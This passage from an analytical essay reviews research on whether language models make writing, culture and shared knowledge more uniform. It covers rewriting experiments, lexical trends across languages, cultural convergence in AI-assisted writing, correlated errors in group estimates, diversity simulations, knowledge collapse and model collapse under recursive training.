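Essays can all move in the same direction without becoming more alike, because the distances between them stay the same if they all move equally far. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the edited essays as less diverse, but they rely largely on two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, which can distort distances.

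Their third study compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classified as human-written and one it classified as model-generated. The abstract reports that the generated reviews gave scores one point higher, but the averages in the text, 4.43 and 4.13, differ by only 0.3. The generated reviews were more likely to comment on reproducibility and less likely to comment on clarity. These results compare averages, so they don't show whether the generated reviews were more like one another than the human reviews were.

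*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much texts differ from one another. It covers seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts, and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. In one experiment, three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science preprints, all from before ChatGPT.

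They gave each text a complexity score by averaging five features, including type-token ratio, Shannon diversity and the distance between grammatically linked words. The table shows how rewriting changed the variance of that score for two of the prompts.

| | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, fix grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, fix grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
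| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −50% | −24% |

All the changes were statistically significant except the 16% fall and the 23% rise. Sourati and colleagues give the range of significant reductions as 21% to 50%, although one works out at 18%. Rewriting therefore usually made the texts more uniform in complexity, but not with every model and prompt.

Complexity is only one aspect of style, so equally complex texts could still have very different voices. Some of the features also depend on length, so part of the fall could come from texts becoming more similar in length.

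Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserved meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals. A high similarity score is weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same, so this finding may not contradict the results for the student essays. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used OpenAI embeddings, unaided stories had an average similarity of 0.83 to GPT-4 ideas that their writers had never seen. Embedding similarity can also stay high when a rewrite reverses a text's conclusion. Four members of Sourati's team read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated nearly all of them as very similar in meaning, but rewriting may preserve the events of a story better than the position of an argument.

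### Traces of the author

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a text hides its writer's traits. They used Facebook posts, student essays, speeches from the US Congress and reactions to news articles, by people whose traits they knew from records or questionnaires. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

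| | Guessing | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 |

Sourati and colleagues describe the average loss as about six points. The classifiers were not much better than guessing before the rewriting, which removed between 36% (for gender) and 85% (for age group) of their advantage over guessing. When the classifiers were wrong, they more often labeled writers as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic.

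Some of this loss may occur because the classifiers' training data included no rewritten text. A classifier trained on such text might detect the same traits from other features.

To avoid relying on classifiers, Sourati and colleagues also checked known links between particular words and traits. The gender difference in the use of negative emotion words shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations after rewriting. The correlation between these words and neuroticism stayed about the same (0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after). Other links that they count as lost hardly changed. For example, the correlation between pronouns and extraversion fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant.

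### Trends since ChatGPT

Rewriting experiments show how models change a text, but not how often people publish the changed version. Sourati and colleagues therefore tracked the monthly variance in complexity across about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 preprint abstracts. The data run from 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which end a year earlier. The researchers used a detector to estimate the share of texts written by AI, then tested statistically whether that share helped predict later variance.

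| | Trend before ChatGPT | Sudden change at launch | Trend after launch | AI share predicts variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts | Falling | None detected | Steeper fall | Yes |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Falling | Yes |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling | No |

Variance fell in all three collections after the launch, but the details make it less certain that AI was the cause. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform. Only the news variance dropped suddenly, and the estimated AI share did not predict it. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data.

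A fall in variance also doesn't show that any person's writing changed. Suppose complexity has a variance of 1 among human articles and 0.5 among model-written ones, with the same average in both groups. If models write a fifth of the articles, the total variance falls to 0.9 even though people write as they did before. If the model-written articles are instead more complex on average, by one standard deviation of the human articles, the total rises to 1.06. The total depends on how far apart the two groups' averages are as well as on how varied each group is.

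Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for changes in individual words. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its continuations with the human ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's continuations and only 16 of the human ones. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

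Juzek then counted how often the 20 words that the model overused most in each language appeared in later news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average increase of 15.1% across all 34. Comparison words that the model used about as often as people did became 4.5% less common. Use of the overused words rose by 25.5% in English but fell by 33.2% in Persian. Counting the top 50 words instead gave an average increase of 9.9%.

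The timing is consistent with AI influence, but Juzek acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The sentences come from a changing mix of websites, with no record of which site published each one, so new sources could explain some of the change. Some of the words were also slowly becoming more common before 2022.

A word can become more common without writing becoming more alike. Variety falls if reporters who used five different verbs all switch to "emphasize", but rises if they add "emphasize" to the five. Juzek cites a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues (2025) that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization. Juzek also cautions that the 34 languages are not necessarily becoming more alike.

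Such trends can't show whether a model wrote an article, a model edited it, or a reporter wrote it after picking up the model's vocabulary. They also can't isolate the effect of training against a learned judge, because there was no comparably popular chatbot trained without one.

### Habits people pick up

Evidence that people adopt a model's habits is the thinnest. In the co-writing experiment, the text people typed themselves didn't become more repetitive, but each essay took only about 15 minutes, and habits could take months of use to form.

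De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that after people stop using AI, their ideas on new tasks stay more alike. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that this result comes from a small group of studies and that the two researchers call it preliminary.

Speech is a useful test because people can't paste a model's answer into a spontaneous conversation. Juzek cites work by Yakura and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues that found that AI-favored words have become more common in spoken English, including unscripted speech. Trott mentions similar trends in podcasts and academic talks on YouTube, though speakers may have prepared some of the talks with a model's help. These studies suggest that these words are spreading beyond model-written text, but greater use of certain words doesn't show that speakers have become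 more alike overall.

People might also pick up different habits from different models. When Juzek compared lists of the English words that models overuse, GPT-4.1 mini's ranking correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but only 0.46 with Gemini's. Trott considers whether heavy use of customized models could split language into many personal varieties, but finds that most evidence so far points toward homogenization.

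A stronger test would randomly give some people access to a model for several months, then compare what each group writes without it. If the people who had access wrote more alike than the others, that would indicate they had absorbed the model's style into their own writing.

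## The cultural and epistemic costs, and how large they might be

More uniform writing is harmful only if something valuable disappears with the differences. Critics of language models describe two kinds of loss. Cultural loss occurs when ways of writing that distinguish a community and record what it knows fall out of use. Epistemic loss occurs when a society as a whole knows less or becomes worse at correcting its mistakes. Uniform style would be enough to cause some of these losses, but others require people to share the same ideas, claims and errors too.

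### The cultural argument

The cultural argument has four premises:

1. The way people write carries their identity and some of their local knowledge.
2. Tools that millions of people share favor the dominant forms of a language.
3. People who use those tools write more in the dominant forms.
4. Forms that people write less often lose prestige and eventually users, and the knowledge they carried goes with them.

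There is some evidence for the first two. When a model rewrote text, it hid traces of the writers' age, gender and politics. Reward models gave text converted into African American Language lower scores than the mainstream version.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested the third premise. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A little over half of the writers, chosen at random, got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused. The team compared the texts' embeddings and trained classifiers to tell which country a writer came from.

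| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The emails give the best evidence of a change in style, because they name no foods or festivals. The classifier could barely tell the two groups' emails apart when they were written with suggestions, since always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. But each email gives a reason for the leave, so content may account for some of the drop in accuracy. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain it, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups and the fall among Indians was not statistically significant.

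The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas, but this barely changed what Indians chose to write about. Three of the 36 with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without, and 13.9% chose Christmas with suggestions, compared with 12.5% without. Their descriptions changed more. One Indian who wrote without the model described biryani cooked in Malabar style with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who had suggestions, praised its "rich flavors and spices." Agarwal and colleagues chose these examples by hand, and not all of them fit the pattern. They write that essays about Diwali written with the model lost details such as firecrackers, but the one they print mentions fireworks.

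The suggestions also widened the range of words within each Indian essay, while Indian and American essays became harder to tell apart. Indians had a lower type-token ratio than Americans without the suggestions, but the difference vanished with them.

The direction of the change is less certain than the title implies. The two groups' texts moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together when only the Indians had suggestions, and 0.12 closer when only the Americans did. The difference fits a pull toward American norms, but the Indians also took more of their text from the model (53% of characters, against 42% for the Americans), which could explain part of it. The significance test for similarity treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although they come from only 118 people. Like most experiments with finished models, this one can't show which part of the model's training caused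 the pull.

Indians saved 35% of their time with the suggestions and Americans 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract's claim that Americans gained more efficiency holds only for speed per accepted suggestion.

### What print and schooling erased

Print and compulsory schooling also spread dominant forms of language, over centuries. In 1490 the printer William Caxton told of a merchant who asked a woman in Kent for "eggs" and was not understood, because her word was "eyren". By about 1700 printers had settled most English spellings, and "eyren" had fallen out of use. Local words have continued to disappear. In 2016 the linguist Adrian Leemann and colleagues compared answers from about 30,000 users of a phone app with a survey of English dialects from the 1950s. "Splinter" had replaced nearly all the older regional words for a sliver of wood, though "spelk" survived in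 the northeast.

Grammar and accent were harder to standardize. Schoolbooks have condemned double negatives since the eighteenth century, and many English speakers still use them. William Labov found in surveys of American speech that vowels in Chicago, Detroit and Buffalo moved further from those of other regions during much of the twentieth century, despite national broadcasting and near-universal schooling.

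The heaviest losses were whole languages. In 1794 Henri Grégoire reported to France's revolutionary government that at least six million people there did not know French. Breton had roughly a million speakers in 1950 and about 200,000 by 2018. A written standard was only part of the cause. Schools also punished children for speaking Breton, good jobs required French, and parents stopped using Breton at home. In German-speaking Switzerland, children also learn to write a standard language at school, yet people of every class still speak dialect.

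This history weakens the fourth premise. People can use one form of a language for official writing and another with family and friends, so a chatbot that tidies office email need not change how they communicate in private. The risk is greater if they also rely on models for private messages and family stories. Print also standardized form more than content, since printers could use the same spelling in orthodox and heretical texts. A model offers wording and ideas together, so someone who wants help with their English when describing their dinner may also get a more generic description.

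A common standard has benefits too, especially for people writing in a second language. Nearly all the Indian participants in the experiment reported speaking English, but most had another first language, and the suggestions saved them about a minute and a half per text. Writers could get that benefit without losing details like the Malabar recipe if a tool helped with grammar and left the content to them.

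People may also react against a form that seems imposed on them. In the early 1960s Labov found that some residents of Martha's Vineyard, a Massachusetts island popular with tourists, exaggerated local vowels, which he interpreted as a way to set themselves apart from visitors. Trott suggests that people could similarly start to avoid em dashes and other features they associate with chatbots.

Uniform style alone could weaken a regional voice, but local knowledge is lost only if content becomes uniform. Agarwal and colleagues measured convergence within a single session, in texts that a model had partly written. The claim that such convergence would cause a community's way of writing to lose standing or users over the years still rests on historical cases, some of which support it and some of which count against it.

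### A hundred opinions that count as five

Averaging many people's estimates works because their errors partly cancel. If the people consult the same model, they may make the same errors, which averaging does not remove.

Suppose n people each make an estimate with error variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² for the individual terms plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

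Variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 people with a correlation of 0.2, m is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8.

| Correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
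| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many people join, the effective number of independent opinions, m, can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between people's opinions. If ρ is 0.2, going from 100 people to 1,000 adds about a fifth of one independent opinion.

A shared model can still be worth consulting if it makes each person more accurate. Suppose it cuts everyone's error variance by 90% but raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.2. Each person's estimate is then much more accurate, and so is the average of any group of fewer than 46 people, such as a small committee. In larger groups, such as the respondents to a large opinion survey, the unaided average is more accurate. With 100 people, the error variance of the aided average is about twice that of the unaided one.

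People's opinions were also correlated before they used the model, because they read the same newspapers and search results. If that correlation was 0.1, 100 opinions were worth only about nine independent ones, and raising it to 0.2 roughly halves that number.

This harm arises only if the content becomes uniform. If 100 people reached their estimates separately and a model then polished their prose, the errors in their estimates would be no more correlated than before. Uniform style could still mislead readers, who might mistake 100 separate reviews for copies because they sound alike.

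The value of 0.2 is an illustration. To measure the real value, researchers would have to give people questions with known answers, with and without access to the same model, and compare their errors. The similarity scores from co-writing experiments can't be used instead, because they don't measure whether essays contain the same mistakes.

### Searching in different places

Variety may also help a group find good solutions, since people who approach a problem differently get stuck in different places. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known case for this with a simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. From its current position it tried each step in turn,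 moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three helped. The next member of the group started from that point, and the search ended when no member could improve on the result.

In one run, with step sizes of up to 12, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 working alone, and ten chosen at random averaged 85.6. As a group, the random ten outscored the best ten, 94.7 to 93.2. The best solvers had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck at the same points. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability" and added a theorem giving conditions under which this holds.

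The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. Its assumptions imply that a group with every type of solver always finds the best solution, and that the best type alone sometimes fails. It then compares two equally large groups, one drawn at random and big enough that it almost certainly includes every type, and the other made up only of the best type. No employer chooses between such groups, which with six types could be, for instance, 50 solvers drawn at random and 50 identical solvers who are the best of 10,000.

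Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but disputed that diversity explained it. If it did, groups chosen to be as diverse as possible should do best, but every such group Thompson tried scored below the median of 200 random groups. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that the models can't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Groups of the best performers can do better than random ones if neighboring solutions have similar values.

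The concern about homogenization needs only a weaker claim, which Thompson accepts: ten copies of one solver do no better than one, because each copy gets stuck exactly where the first did. In the run described above, the best single solver scored 87.3, and ten copies of it would have scored the same. Replacing the copies with the ten best solvers adds 5.9 points, and replacing those with random ones adds another 1.5. The dispute is over the 1.5 points, but a loss of variety so severe that everyone searched in the same way would lower the score by far more.

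People who use the same chatbot may start from the same few suggestions, though they can reject its first idea. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model shows its users. In the two domains tested, leading models often gave only a small, standard part of a large set of valid answers. De Rooij and Biskjaer's review found that people's ideas became more alike when they worked with AI. We can't tell from the simulation whether groups of people then solve problems less well. That harm would again arise only if content or methods became uniform, since a team could write all its reports in one style and still try different solutions.

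### Knowledge that few people hold

A model may also leave out facts and views that are rare. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) asks whether cheap access to common knowledge could make a society forget the rest. The paper represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails, and simulates 25 people over 100 rounds:

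1. Each person can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI sample from the middle, or buy nothing.
2. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples.
3. People earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, and they use past rounds to judge which kind of sample pays better.
4. Every ten rounds a new generation takes the current public curve for the full range of knowledge.

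Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson reports these increases as 2.3 and 3.2 times, but by these figures the second should be about 4.4 times.

The result depends heavily on the settings. The default AI sample excludes everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over two fifths of the curve. The effect is minimal if the sample excludes only what is beyond two standard deviations. The damage is also smaller when people quickly notice that rare knowledge is more valuable. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails but doesn't keep narrowing. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, so the figures illustrate a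 mechanism and don't forecast its size.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes another route to the same outcome. In its model, the effort people put into learning about their own situation also adds a little to the knowledge everyone shares. An AI agent that gives good personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile, so shared knowledge shrinks. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can be beneficial overall, while very accurate AI can push shared knowledge below a threshold from which it keeps falling. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects to popular accounts that present this collapse as certain. It occurs in the model only if people cut their effort sharply when advice improves and the AI is accurate enough. Making models' output more varied would not prevent the collapse, because it could happen even if the AI gave every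 person advice that differed in style and content.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims models make. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompts such as a request for an essay, and had another model break the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. They grouped claims that implied each other, so different wordings of one claim counted once. The score is the effective number of different claims, based on Shannon diversity. For comparison, they extracted claims the same way from up to 40 web pages from Google's results for each topic.

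| | Effective number of different claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | About 940 |
| Average model, given search results | About 1,600 |
| Best model (GPT-5) | 2,621 |
| Web pages from a Google search | 3,110 |

The search pages contained 18.7% more variety than the best model's answers and over three times as much as the average model's answers from memory. Wright and colleagues regard the first figure as a minimum because their sample covered less of what the web pages contained. But variety rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen, with the largest increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3, which suggests that models don't always get narrower.

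The comparison is between populations. Few people read 40 web pages about a topic or send a chatbot 200 prompts about it. A person who opens the first search result may see fewer claims than one who reads a chatbot's answer, but a thousand people who open different pages will together see more claims than a thousand who read the chatbot's answers.

The measure also counts false claims. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, and Wright and colleagues attribute this to larger models memorizing more. Some of the extra variety could instead come from mistakes, as it could in the comparisons of base and tuned models.

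Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about topics tied to eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models answered in English, and their claims matched the English articles significantly better for five countries and the local-language articles significantly better for none. This is the most direct evidence that models underrepresent local knowledge, though it concerns only content. It doesn't show that anyone has forgotten that knowledge, which is still on Wikipedia. It also doesn't show that a learned judge was responsible, because the study didn't compare base models with tuned ones, and the cause may instead be that English text dominated the training data.

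### When model text becomes training text

Models could narrow further if they train on text that earlier models wrote. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues called the result model collapse. As Peterson explains, rare material disappears first, because each model learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output. Later the output can settle on a narrow range that hardly resembles the original data. In one example, a small model had to continue a passage about English church towers, and by the ninth generation it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

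Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured the diversity of wording, sentence structure and meaning in stories written by successive models. They fine-tuned a small model on human stories from Reddit, had it write new ones, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those, and continued for six generations. Each measure runs from 0 to 100.

| Stories | Human | First model | Sixth model |
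|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct three-word runs | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Variety of sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Variety of meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Most of the loss in variety of wording came before any model had trained on another's output. The first model learned from human stories, and its sampling settings, which skipped unlikely words, probably contributed to the loss. Recursive training mainly reduced the variety of sentence structure and hardly changed the variety of meaning. It can therefore make style more uniform without narrowing content. However, Guo and colleagues add that the later stories were less coherent, so some of the variety of meaning may have come from confusion.

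They conclude that diversity falls fastest in creative tasks, but that isn't true of wording. Between the first and sixth models, distinct three-word sequences fell by 13% in stories and by 28% in news summaries. The summaries used the most cautious sampling settings, which may explain the difference.

These experiments discard the old data after each generation, whereas the web keeps its old pages. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations by training small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The error still rose when a larger number of model-written stories replaced the old data, so the size of the training set doesn't explain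 the difference.

A simplified version of the mathematics explains the difference. If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, every generation adds one unit of error, so ten generations add ten units. If the data accumulates, generation i supplies only 1/i of the pool and adds about 1/i² units. Ten generations then add about 1.5 units, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

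Keeping the original data therefore prevents the worst decline, but something may still be lost. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that a model trained on an accumulated mixture still does worse than one trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured error in their language models, not variety. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it doesn't test whether the variety of human prose survives.

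The evidence on adding new human text is mixed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports research in which regular additions of real data prevented collapse. When Guo and colleagues used new human stories for roughly a fifth of each generation's training set, the decline in variety slowed only slightly. Both findings can be right, because a model's error can stay under control while its range of wording and sentence structure shrinks.

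Learned judges can make the loop worse. In another version of the experiment, Guo and colleagues used a classifier trained on human judgments of acceptable English to remove the lowest-scoring 20% of each generation's stories, and variety fell considerably faster. They suggest that quality filters favor common, less inventive text.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a related result for an idealized model in which the data follow a bell curve. When all outputs join the pool, with 200 added per generation, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its original value. When only the outputs closest to a fixed target join, the variance eventually falls to zero, even though the original data remains in the pool. The target can represent incomplete reference data or a preference, as in best-of-n selection. The variance falls as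 a power of the number of generations, which may be slow. If that power were −0.5, the variance would take about 100 generations to drop to a tenth. The proof assumes that every generation selects toward the same target. On the web, people with different tastes decide what to publish, which should slow the narrowing or prevent it.

None of these experiments measures the web itself. Nobody knows exactly how much of its text models have written, or how much of that text developers remove before training. A feedback loop can also form without training, because chatbots often search the web before they answer and may retrieve pages that repeat earlier chatbot answers. Wright and colleagues warn that search results would then stop adding variety.

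Detecting model-written text wouldn't solve this problem. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best movies of all time and then writes an article about its list. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, but a model that trained on it or retrieved it would still get ChatGPT's list.
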